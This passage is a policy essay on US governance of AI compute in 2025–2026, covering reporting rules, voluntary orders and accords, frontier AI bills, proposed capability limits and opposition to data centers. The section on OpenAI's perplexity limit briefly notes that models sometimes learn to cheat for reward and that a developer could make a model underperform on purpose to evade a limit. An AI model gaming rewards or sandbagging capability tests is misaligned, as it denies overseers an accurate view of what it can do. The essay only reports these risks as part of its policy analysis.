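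The Energy Information Administration, the department's statistics agency, can also require energy users to answer its surveys. Its regular survey of commercial buildings covers only a sample, and years pass between editions. In early 2024 the agency used an emergency procedure to get electricity-use figures faster from cryptocurrency miners, who also run buildings full of computers. A trade group and a mining company sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The lawsuit challenged the emergency procedure, so a data-center survey that went through the usual public comment period would be easier to defend in court.

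Suppose a utility reports that it sold 1.2 million megawatt-hours to data centers in one quarter. A quarter has about 2,190 hours, so the average load was

1,200,000 ÷ 2,190 ≈ 548 megawatts.

That much electricity would run about 390,000 H100s, enough for about 12 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each during the quarter. But the utility's customers could have completed none of these runs and used the electricity to answer chatbot questions, stream films or store hospital records.

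The figure also leaves out electricity a data center generates itself. If a 1,000-megawatt campus gets 800 megawatts from its own gas turbines, the figure includes only the 200 megawatts the utility supplies. Several of the largest AI projects plan to generate much of their own power, so the reports may be least complete for the sites that matter most to AI safety.

The reports can still help officials. A sudden jump in a utility's sales shows that someone has opened a large site, and a regulator who knows which chips are there can check whether the owner's claims about compute are plausible. But the utility doesn't know who is renting the chips or what they are training, and has no reason to ask, whereas Biden's order sought this information from the developer.

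### The June 2026 order and licensing

Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI is the closest the administration has come to a general system for reviewing models. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days of early access, but officials postponed the signing after industry complained about overregulation, Washington Technology reports. The final order cut the access period to 30 days.

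Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners get the model early so they can fix weaknesses in their own systems. The government could therefore get access well over 30 days before the public does, or not at all if the developer doesn't volunteer.

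The order does not prohibit licensing, although news reports also described it as doing so. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot claim that the order's section on frontier models gave them power to create such a system. The clause does not stop Congress from creating one or a president from asking Congress to do so, and the order separately preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws.

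The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of how well they can hack, not on how much compute was used to train them. A model trained with 10²⁷ operations could fall outside the system if it were bad at hacking, while a small specialized model could fall inside it. The test is a sensible way to look for cyber risk, but the government learns nothing from it about a training run until there is a model to test. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may also not know in advance whether their models qualify.

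The Congressional Research Service identified other gaps in July 2026. Major developers could decline to take part, the definition could turn out too narrow, and 30 days might not be long enough to find the risks. It also saw the government's focus shift from whether a system would behave as people wanted, under Biden's order, to mainly cyberattacks, under Trump's. A related memorandum that Trump signed on June 5 directs defense and intelligence officials to work with industry on protecting data centers, including through joint testing. This resembles the security help IFP wanted for its special compute zones, but the memorandum doesn't require anything of the companies.

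In practice, the arrangement has been less voluntary than the order describes. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposed licensing law as in effect a written version of the administration's current approach. If that is right, the United States has something like licensing without a licensing statute. Companies would then face the delay of licensing with fewer protections, since a statute would normally set deadlines and public criteria and allow appeals.

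Ropes & Gray expected social and commercial pressure to make the voluntary system harder to refuse. When most companies in an industry take part, those that stay out can look careless, and their customers and insurers may begin to expect participation. This is plausible for a handful of famous AI companies, but a little-known developer would face much less pressure.

### The September accord

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting Trump at the White House. They promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, this left the United States with a self-regulatory system for major developers.

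Stan (2026) reports, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, that companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. An auditor with good access could learn far more about a model than anyone could from an electricity meter. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the accord is "morally binding", so a company that breaks its promise breaks no law. The accord will be worth much more if an auditor publishes an unfavorable finding and keeps the contract.

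### Quotas for other countries, none at home

No cap on American compute is in force. The closest rule the government has written is the January 2025 set of country quotas on chip exports. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that most of the world fell into a middle tier. A provider there could raise its cap by meeting strong security standards and accepting strict reporting rules, or its government could negotiate an agreement with Washington. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could not buy advanced chips at all.

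The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the quotas, which left them with almost no practical effect. But the department still hadn't formally rescinded them when the law firm Pillsbury analyzed the situation, and exporters who ignored them could in theory face penalties for up to five years.

### Three bills for frontier models

Congress has considered a great deal of AI legislation and passed little of it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. By December members had put forward three serious proposals for frontier AI, besides the moratorium and superintelligence bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They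 differ in when the regulator steps in:

- **FRONTIER Act:** Independent organizations would evaluate models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes, placed heavier duties on larger developers, including audits and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, leads the revised version.
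- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This is licensing of release, with independent organizations doing the testing.
- **SAFE AI Act:** Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the company used them internally or released them. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published it as a discussion draft. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three.

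Whether a rule covers internal use or only release matters a lot. A developer could train a model that is excellent at AI research, never sell it, and use 100,000 copies to design its successor. SAFE would require tests before the copies started work, while MONITOR would not require approval until the developer wanted to release something.

SAFE also comes closest to a cap on compute. It would let CAISI, the federal office that tests models, make a company set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", of which compute is the most obvious. CAISI could, for example, limit a company's next training run to twice the size of its last one. If the last run took 10²⁷ operations, the next could take 2 × 10²⁷, which Anthropic could complete in about 12 weeks at the New Carlisle site as it was in March 2026. Anthropic would then have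 to use the chips for something else. The limit would restrict one use of the data center but would not affect its permits or power supply.

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three proposals regulate models and their developers rather than data centers, so a company could build a 5-gigawatt data center without triggering any of them. A compute threshold might still help decide which models count as "advanced", as it does in California.

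SAFE's main weakness is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has been doubling every seven months. Over 18 months that means

2^(18/7) ≈ 6 times the capacity.

By the time regulators began work, the industry's biggest site would therefore be six times as large as when Congress voted. Sponsors will also have to reintroduce their bills when the new Congress meets in January 2027, although Democrats will then control it.

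### OpenAI's limit on capability

On November 30, 2026, two companies offered restraint of their own. At OpenAI, Altman and Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Constantin's report in The Next Web.

To calculate it, take a passage and record the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N,

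perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N))^(1/N).

Suppose a model gives the four words of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity. In practice, models predict pieces of words, and a fair comparison would need the same text and the same way of counting for every model.

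Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number, improves steadily with training, and has a known connection to compute. Research that Jared Kaplan led at OpenAI in 2020 found that the natural logarithm of perplexity falls by about 11 percent for each tenfold increase in training compute. For example, ten times the compute would lower a model's logarithm from 2 to 1.78, and its perplexity from about 7.4 to about 5.9.

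A floor of 5.9 would thus allow this developer to use ten times as much compute with its present methods. If its researchers found a way to get the same result from a tenth of the compute, it would reach the floor without using more compute than it does now. The limit's main advantage over a fixed cap on operations is that it adjusts automatically for better algorithms. But it restricts only what a developer may achieve in one kind of training, and doesn't limit how many chips the developer may own.

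Kaplan, now at Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections: perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could easily game it, and limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success, which can make the model far better at programming without improving its ability to predict ordinary text.

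The last objection is the most serious for anyone hoping to slow AI development. A developer that had reached the limit could move its idle chips to reinforcement learning and keep improving the model. This kind of training may also be harder to control, because models sometimes learn to cheat for the reward. Gaming the perplexity measure looks easier to fix, since an outside tester could use secret passages, although a developer could still make its model predict text badly on purpose. A workable agreement would probably need to test both perplexity and what models can do.

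### Anthropic's training delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had unilaterally delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities.

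The training delay is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, and unlike OpenAI's proposal, it doesn't depend on anyone else agreeing. But its effect may be tiny. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Other developers keep working during the delay, and Anthropic can use it to prepare.

The pause doesn't reduce Anthropic's compute either. At 40 percent utilization, the New Carlisle site as it was in March 2026 could perform about 10²⁷ operations in six weeks, ten times the old reporting threshold. Anthropic can use that capacity to serve customers or run smaller experiments. The pause limits when one training run may start, and the company can end the pause at any time.

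Neither offer conflicts with the two companies' support for the buildout. OpenAI has leased a 10-gigawatt campus, and Anthropic has asked for at least 50 gigawatts of capacity for the US industry by 2028. A company with rent to pay on that scale has good reason to prefer a limit on its most capable model to a limit on its chips, because it can still use the chips to serve customers. The offers may still be sincere, since someone whose main fear is one extremely capable system might choose the same kind of limit. But a government would need inspectors or trusted auditors to enforce either limit, because counting data centers would not be enough.

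The table shows where each measure stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporting** | | |
| Biden's 2023 duty | Training runs, security, tests and clusters | Repealed January 20, 2025 |
| Commerce Department rule | Quarterly notices of large runs and clusters | Proposed September 2024, never final |
| State frontier AI laws | Safety frameworks and incidents | Enacted in California, New York and Illinois |
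| Utility reports | Electricity sold to data centers | Part of the 2026 permitting act, signed December 3, 2026, according to a sponsor's fact sheet on the bill |
| **Licensing** | | |
| June 2026 order | Early government access to models with strong hacking ability | Voluntary |
| September 2026 accord | Outside audits and internal controls | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluation of advanced models, with power to block them | Proposed |
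| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests before internal use or release | Discussion draft |
| Federal license to train a model in the US | Training runs | Absent |
| **Caps** | | |
| Country quotas | Chip exports | Unenforced since May 2025 |
| SAFE AI Act's limits on growth | Capabilities or inputs such as compute | Discussion draft |
| OpenAI's perplexity limit | Models' ability to predict text | Proposed as an agreement among companies |
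| Anthropic's delay | The start of one training run | Voluntary and temporary |
| Legal cap on US compute | A run, a company or the whole country | Absent |

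## Did promoting compute cause the retreat from restricting it?

The federal government dropped its reporting requirement in the same two years that it began helping companies build data centers. Promoting compute might have caused that retreat by leading officials to judge rules by whether they slow America down instead of whether they prevent harm. It might have made agencies partners of the companies they should be independent of. Or it might have made the economy so dependent on AI spending that limits became too expensive to consider. But a new president, lobbying by chip exporters and doubts about compute thresholds could have produced much the same result.

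### Objective drift

Suppose a law limits trucks to 40 tons and states the reason, which is that a bridge would collapse under 50. A trucking company that wants a higher limit has to show that the bridge is stronger than engineers thought. If the law states no reason, the company can argue about jobs and foreign competitors instead, and officials have no agreed standard for refusing.

Gupta and Reddie think US rules on compute went through what they call "objective drift". Officials feared that AI would help people make weapons or attack computer systems, but they never defined how much help was too much. They wrote the rules in terms of computing operations and chip performance, which they could measure. Anyone who disliked a threshold could then treat it as a question of industrial competitiveness.

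Gupta and Reddie's main example is the end of the country quotas on compute. In May 2025 the Commerce Department justified ending them by citing the burden on American companies and the damage to diplomacy, but did not address the weapons the quotas were meant to prevent. That December the administration let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that the debate over these sales was also a negotiation over business interests, because nobody had to show that misuse had become less likely.

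Both examples concern exports, but the domestic reporting duty also showed signs of drift before Trump returned to office. Biden's Commerce Department defended its proposed reporting rule largely as a way to keep the defense industry competitive. A later administration can easily repeal a rule with that purpose by saying it makes the industry less competitive.

If Gupta and Reddie are right, rules tied to a definite harm should survive better. California's SB 53 fits this prediction. Besides its compute threshold, it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it remains in force. The June 2026 federal order on frontier models fits badly. It addresses a specific danger, hacking, and relies on a test of what models can do, but this didn't protect it from an argument about competitiveness. *Trump's AI Order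 Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan 2026) recounts that Trump called off the first signing hours before the ceremony, saying he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China. He signed a weaker version two weeks later.

### Whether compute measures danger

Gupta and Reddie also argue that compute thresholds deserve to be vulnerable, because they apply to the wrong systems. One of their examples is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to recognize radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Training such a model takes little compute, while a developer could use 10²⁶ operations to train a system that mostly helps people write emails. Gupta and Reddie would define AI weapons by their intended use or demonstrated abilities. Independent testers would measure those abilities continuously, and officials would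 adjust any compute thresholds to match the results.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that compute is a way to decide which companies to question. A tax office may likewise audit people with high incomes more often without believing that high incomes cause fraud. Under Biden's reporting requirement, a company that crossed the threshold had to hand over its safety test results, which are evidence of what its models can do.

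Compute may also be a better guide to some dangers than to others. Gupta and Reddie focus on weapons, but people who fear losing control of AI worry most about the most capable general systems, which have generally taken enormous amounts of compute to train. Regulators can also apply a compute threshold before training begins, when there is no model to test.

The two sides disagree less than the phrase "LLM mirage" suggests. Gupta and Reddie say that compute matters and that benchmarks also have problems, since developers can train for the test and whoever runs the tests gains power. Their criticism supports a better reporting duty at least as well as it supports having no reporting duty.

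### The race as an argument against rules

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a broader version of this shift. Abiri, a law professor, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The belief makes sense only if all of these are true:

- A developer that moves faster gains a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow developers down substantially.
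- The security gained from the lead outweighs the danger of having fewer safeguards.

Abiri rejects all of them. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, so a country could give up a permanent safeguard for a lead that soon disappears. He also argues that good rules can speed up innovation by making companies' duties clear. Much of his evidence for this comes from environmental rules and the car industry, so it is only a rough guide to AI.

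China offers a more direct test of the claim that any country with serious AI rules will lose the race. Since 2023 its developers have had to register public chatbots and test them before release, partly by asking thousands of politically sensitive questions. A model must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". Sheehan reports that some companies waited several months for approval and others left the field, but Chinese developers then largely caught up with American ones. He thinks talent, money and computing power matter far more than regulation, and he doesn't credit the rules for the progress. China's experience therefore refutes the claim, though the companies that gave up show that rules can hurt developers.

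Abiri gives plenty of evidence that people use the race to argue against rules. In their March 2025 submissions on the Action Plan, for example, OpenAI and Google connected state AI laws to America's position in the world. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI until March 2026, warned that 1,200 different state laws might make America lose the race, according to Fortune (2026). It is much harder to show that the argument changes what governments do. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned of losing to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

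The race argument can also support opposite policies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the Biden administration used it to justify restricting chip exports and the Trump administration then used it to justify deregulation. Opponents of safety rules were also using it before the federal push for data centers. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would let China take the lead.

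The cancelled signing in May 2026 is the best evidence that the argument about a race has weakened a rule. The president gave that argument as his reason for cancelling, and the rule changed within two weeks. But the same argument was already supporting faster construction. If belief in a race led the administration both to build more and to regulate less, the construction didn't cause the deregulation.

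### What experiments and polls can tell us

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether talk of a race with China lowers support for domestic AI rules. In a simple version, researchers would describe a proposed rule to two randomly assigned groups, warn one of them that China might overtake the US, and compare their support.

The closest experiment, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, was part of a 2019 survey of Americans. All respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles, chosen at random: a call for the US to invest heavily to stay ahead, a warning that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, or the same warning with an appeal to common humanity. Respondents then said how much they agreed with spending more on military AI and with cooperating with China, including on safety standards.

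The call to stay ahead changed little. Only the plain warning about war had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military spending by 27 percent. Answers about the two policies were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so most people didn't see them as opposites. This suggests that people can want to compete and still want safety standards. But even the people who read no article had heard about an arms race, so the experiment could not measure the effect of mentioning it. It also included no questions about domestic rules.

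In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans in a pilot experiment whether the government should restrict or encourage a technology. On a scale where higher scores meant more encouragement, respondents gave an advanced domestic technology an average of 3.5 and the same kind of technology from a competitor 2.6. Rivalry seems to make people want to restrict the rival's technology. The pilot doesn't show whether it also makes them more lenient toward their own country's companies. The sample is also too small for the exact numbers to be reliable.

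Polls that ask people to choose between safety and leadership usually favor safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, by Swartz, reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research polled in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead to China. The company had found much the same a year earlier, when most voters also wanted to keep the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll for a coalition of artists and writers, who have their own reasons to want rules. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Americans said in July 2026 that US leadership was extremely or very important.

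These polls suggest that the China argument fails to win over a majority. They don't measure how many supporters change their minds because of it, since they lack a comparison group that didn't hear it. If talk of a race with China weakened federal rules, it probably did so by persuading officials, who can cancel a signing without voters' approval.

### Governments that promote and police

A government that promotes an industry may be slow to punish it. In 1954, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to license reactors. A federal appeals court found in 1971 that the commission's approach to environmental reviews made "a mockery" of the National Environmental Policy Act. Hearings the following year revealed that some of the commission's researchers doubted its standards for emergency cooling. Congress split the agency in a 1974 law, giving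 safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another body.

The Minerals Management Service had an even stronger incentive to be lenient. From 1982 it leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. In 2009 it approved BP's plan for the Macondo well under a categorical exclusion, without a detailed environmental review. The well blew out in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history. The national commission on the spill concluded that the pursuit of revenue had come to dominate the agency's work. After the spill, the Interior Department split the agency into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

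Neither agency abolished its own rules. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed every commercial reactor it promoted. Judging by these cases, an agency that promotes an industry will regulate it weakly, with lenient reviews and a reluctance to impose penalties. Weak regulation is different from a president repealing a duty on his first day in office, so this mechanism explains little of what happened in January 2025. Splitting an agency also has a drawback. Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission say it became too cautious, since it takes the blame for an accident but gets little credit for cheap electricity.

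The warning matters more for future rules. The Commerce Department is already responsible for testing models and arranging finance for data centers, and all three serious frontier-AI bills would put the new regulator there too. An official might then have to decide whether to block a model whose developer needs the income from it to repay a loan the department arranged.

The export deal for the H200 looks even more like offshore oil. The government licenses the sales and takes a share of the revenue, which Trump set at 25 percent. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, a million chips would bring the Treasury

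1,000,000 × $30,000 × 0.25 = $7.5 billion.

An official who refused a license would cost the government that money. Owning shares in AI companies would give the government a similar problem. In June 2026 Trump hinted that he favored the government taking stakes in top AI companies (Ma 2026). Sacks objected to the idea. If the government owned a tenth of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that reduced the company's value by 5 percent would cost taxpayers $5 billion on paper.

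The CHIPS Act shows that one department can both promote and restrict an industry when a law sets the terms. Companies that took its subsidies had to agree not to substantially expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. The subsidies made this condition easier to enforce, because the government could demand the money back if a company broke it.

Even that example became weaker in August 2025, when the government agreed to convert most of its remaining support for the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10 percent. As part of the deal, it gave up repayment and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion it had already paid. Conditions can survive alongside promotion, but only as long as officials want to keep them.

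### How much of the economy depends on AI

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total includes energy, equipment, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. For 2026, Fortune reported capital budgets of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. These total as much as $740 billion, about 80 percent more than the four companies spent in 2025.

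The companies are also borrowing heavily. Reuters reported in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank of England considered AI debt a growing risk to the financial system. Pension funds and insurers that buy these bonds have a reason to want the data centers kept busy.

Sacks made the political argument in May 2026, writing that AI accounted for 75 percent of economic growth in the first quarter and that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". Bove (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, arrives at a similar share from official figures, in which spending on information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of the quarter's 2 percent growth.

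But those categories include a hospital's billing software and a drug company's laboratories. They also count imported chips as if Americans had made them. Gross domestic product measures what a country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

If a company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 billion, imports rise by $1 billion, and GDP doesn't change. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) subtracts AI imports from AI investment for the third quarter and finds that the two were about equal. Other estimates are higher. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) attributes a third of growth to AI, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports the 1.3-point estimate of Torsten Slok, chief economist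 at the investment firm Apollo.

| Source | Period | AI's contribution to US growth | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bove | First quarter of 2026 | 1.52 of 2 percentage points | Includes unrelated software and research; ignores imports |
| PYMNTS | August 2026 report | About a third | Attributes growth to AI-related developments in general |
| EconoTimes | November 2026 report | About 1.3 percentage points | One economist's estimate for recent growth |
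| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Computer and software investment roughly offset by imports | Leaves out data-center and power-plant construction |

If the buildout slowed, growth elsewhere would also offset some of the economic loss. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while investment in housing fell. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker 2026) reports that data centers are taking construction workers from other projects, and that other nonresidential building has declined since the start of 2025. Some of those workers could return to other projects.

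A fall in AI stocks would also reduce consumer spending. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, estimates that people spend about two cents less for each dollar of stock-market wealth they lose, so a $10 trillion fall would cut spending by $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP. He considers that a heavy drag but probably not enough to cause a recession in an otherwise healthy economy. His estimate covers only consumer spending, and a sudden halt to construction would add to the damage. Sacks's claim is therefore much too strong, but a government facing an election could reasonably fear even a modest downturn.

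### What a late cap would strand

Consider again a one-gigawatt data center that earns $13 billion a year in rent. It costs $1 billion a year to run, and its owner must recover $10 billion a year in construction costs. Suppose the government announces, before construction, a cap on total compute that makes the owner build 40 percent less. The lost profit is

0.4 × ($13 billion − $10 billion − $1 billion) = $0.8 billion a year.

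If the government imposes the same cap after the site opens, the owner has already spent the construction money. Leaving 40 percent of the chips idle then costs

0.4 × ($13 billion − $1 billion) = $4.8 billion a year.

The cap now costs the owner six times as much but does no more for safety. Economists call the idle chips stranded assets, meaning investments that lose their value before the owner recovers their cost. Lenders, landlords and utilities would share the losses, so each would have a reason to oppose the cap. This is the strongest way that promoting compute now can make it harder to restrict later.

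But the argument depends on the chips standing idle. A cap on individual training runs would still let the owner use them for customers or smaller experiments. Waiting three months for a training license could cost this site up to $3 billion in lost income if its chips sat idle, but much less if the owner rented them out in the meantime. A reporting requirement would not idle any chips, and the paperwork would be just as affordable after $3 trillion of construction as before it.

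Dependence also can't explain the January 2025 repeal, because most of this money was still unspent then. As spending reached its highest level in autumn 2026, members of Congress proposed more ways to control frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered limits of their own. Nearly all of these proposals would leave existing data centers running, as we should expect if dependence mainly influences which kind of restriction people are willing to propose.

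### The order of events

Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, the day before the Stargate announcement, but he had promised to do so much earlier. He made the promise at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, according to The Washington Times (2024), and the Republican platform repeated it in July 2024. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records that he revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded dozens of Biden's actions on many subjects, so he could have done it even if he had no interest in data centers.

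The coalition's investors did encourage Trump. Fortune (2024) reports that Marc Andreessen objected to the order's compute threshold and warned of China moving ahead, and that his partner Ben Horowitz said the two had discussed their proposals with Trump over dinner. That July, Trump also told the Republican convention that AI would need twice the country's current electricity. These donors were therefore pressing for lighter rules while Trump was beginning to talk about power for AI. But they endorsed him about seven months after the Iowa promise, so they may have strengthened his commitment without causing it.

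The party difference is also mainly among politicians. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy pollster, found that 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, found no effect of political ideology on support for regulating AI. Biden's order was probably revoked more because it was his than because Republican voters disliked its reporting requirements.

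The end of Executive Order 14141, Biden's conditional offer of federal land, looks different. Trump kept the order for six months, then revoked it in Section 4 of his July order on permits. In the Federal Register text, the revocation is a single sentence between a section offering financial support and one speeding up environmental reviews. The administration replaced Biden's offer with a more generous one that dropped the evaluation of models.

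In this case, promoting compute did directly displace a safety duty. Partisanship also mattered, since the White House complained about climate and diversity requirements, but it doesn't by itself explain why the order stayed in force until its replacement was ready. Losing the duty had little practical effect because no company appears to have signed a lease under Biden's terms.

Opposition from chip exporters explains the end of the country quotas better than support for domestic data centers does. Transformer reports that Nvidia called export controls misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technology, while a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed tighter controls. Their argument differs from the one for domestic data centers. If compute is a national asset because it is in the US, limiting how much goes abroad makes sense. Sacks instead wanted the world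 to run on American technology. Dropping the quotas sent more compute overseas, so it is poor evidence that enthusiasm for domestic compute caused the retreat from restrictions.

Doubts about compute thresholds also played a part, but they mostly affected the form the rules took. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give people false confidence about smaller ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses a compute threshold but imposes lighter duties. DeepSeek released its efficient R1 model the same day Trump repealed the 2023 order, and Sacks later said R1 showed the repeal was right. Trump had promised the repeal 13 months earlier, so R1 can only have been a later justification. The hacking test in the June 2026 order, however, is the kind of measure that people who distrust compute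 thresholds would choose.

### Reporting, licensing and caps considered separately

A change of party is probably enough to explain the end of the federal reporting duty. Biden's administration promoted data centers while requiring reports, and Kamala Harris would probably have kept both policies if she had won the 2024 election. The race argument may have made it harder to restore the duty later. For example, Trump's December 2025 order challenged state disclosure laws in the name of a national policy with few burdens. But state laws survived, and the 2026 permitting act combined faster construction with some reporting on electricity, so promoting compute looks like a minor obstacle to reporting.

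The US had no domestic license to repeal. In 2023, before the main federal push for data centers, Altman asked Congress for licensing, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to run such a system. Congress didn't pass the proposal, so the absence of a license in 2026 needs no special explanation. Still, the government probably lost 60 days of early access to new models because of concern about China's progress, and that loss weakens oversight. The same concern would be a stronger objection to a required license, because developers would have to wait for permission. The three bills now before Congress suggest that the argument about racing China makes licensing harder to pass but hasn't stopped legislators from considering it.

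Washington has never capped American compute, so it had no cap to retreat from either. Most of the effect of promoting compute on caps is still to come. Each new site adds an owner, lenders and perhaps a utility that would lose money if the government later idled its chips. The buildout has therefore made a cap on total compute much harder to adopt. It has hurt the prospects of a limit on the size of each training run much less, because such a limit would threaten far less of that investment.

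## Whether public opposition to data centers reopens the question of limits

New data centers tend to create owners and lenders with money to lose, but they also tend to anger the people who live nearby. In 2026 most Americans came to oppose having a data center near their home, and New York, Texas and Pennsylvania all made it harder to build one. If people turn against data centers, politicians might find it easier to limit AI itself, or they might only change where data centers are built and who pays for the power.

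### How far opinion moved

In August 2025, Embold Research polled people for Heatmap on whether they would support or oppose a data center near where they lived, and 43 percent were in favor and 42 percent opposed, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. A year later, Embold surveyed 2,045 registered voters by text message and found 75 percent opposed, most of them strongly, as NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports. Heatmap News put opposition at 71 percent in October. The drop from 75 to 71 percent could be mostly noise, but the rise from 42 percent over the year is far too large to be.

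Other pollsters found the same trend, at different levels of opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* reports that 61 percent of 1,320 adult citizens opposed a local data center in June and July 2026, up 12 points in four months. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), opposition to a data center within three miles of people's homes rose from 28 percent in January to half in October. Gallup had already found in March that seven in ten were opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026).

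The lowest figure comes from Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI laboratories. KFGO reports that 34 percent of its respondents opposed a data center near their home, 38 percent supported one, and 28 percent did neither. But 49 percent supported a moratorium on new construction, so some respondents evidently wanted a pause without opposing a data center nearby.

Opposition also grows as data centers get closer to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). Heatmap's 71 percent is therefore a poor guide to how many people would support a national ban.

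### Whether promises win people back

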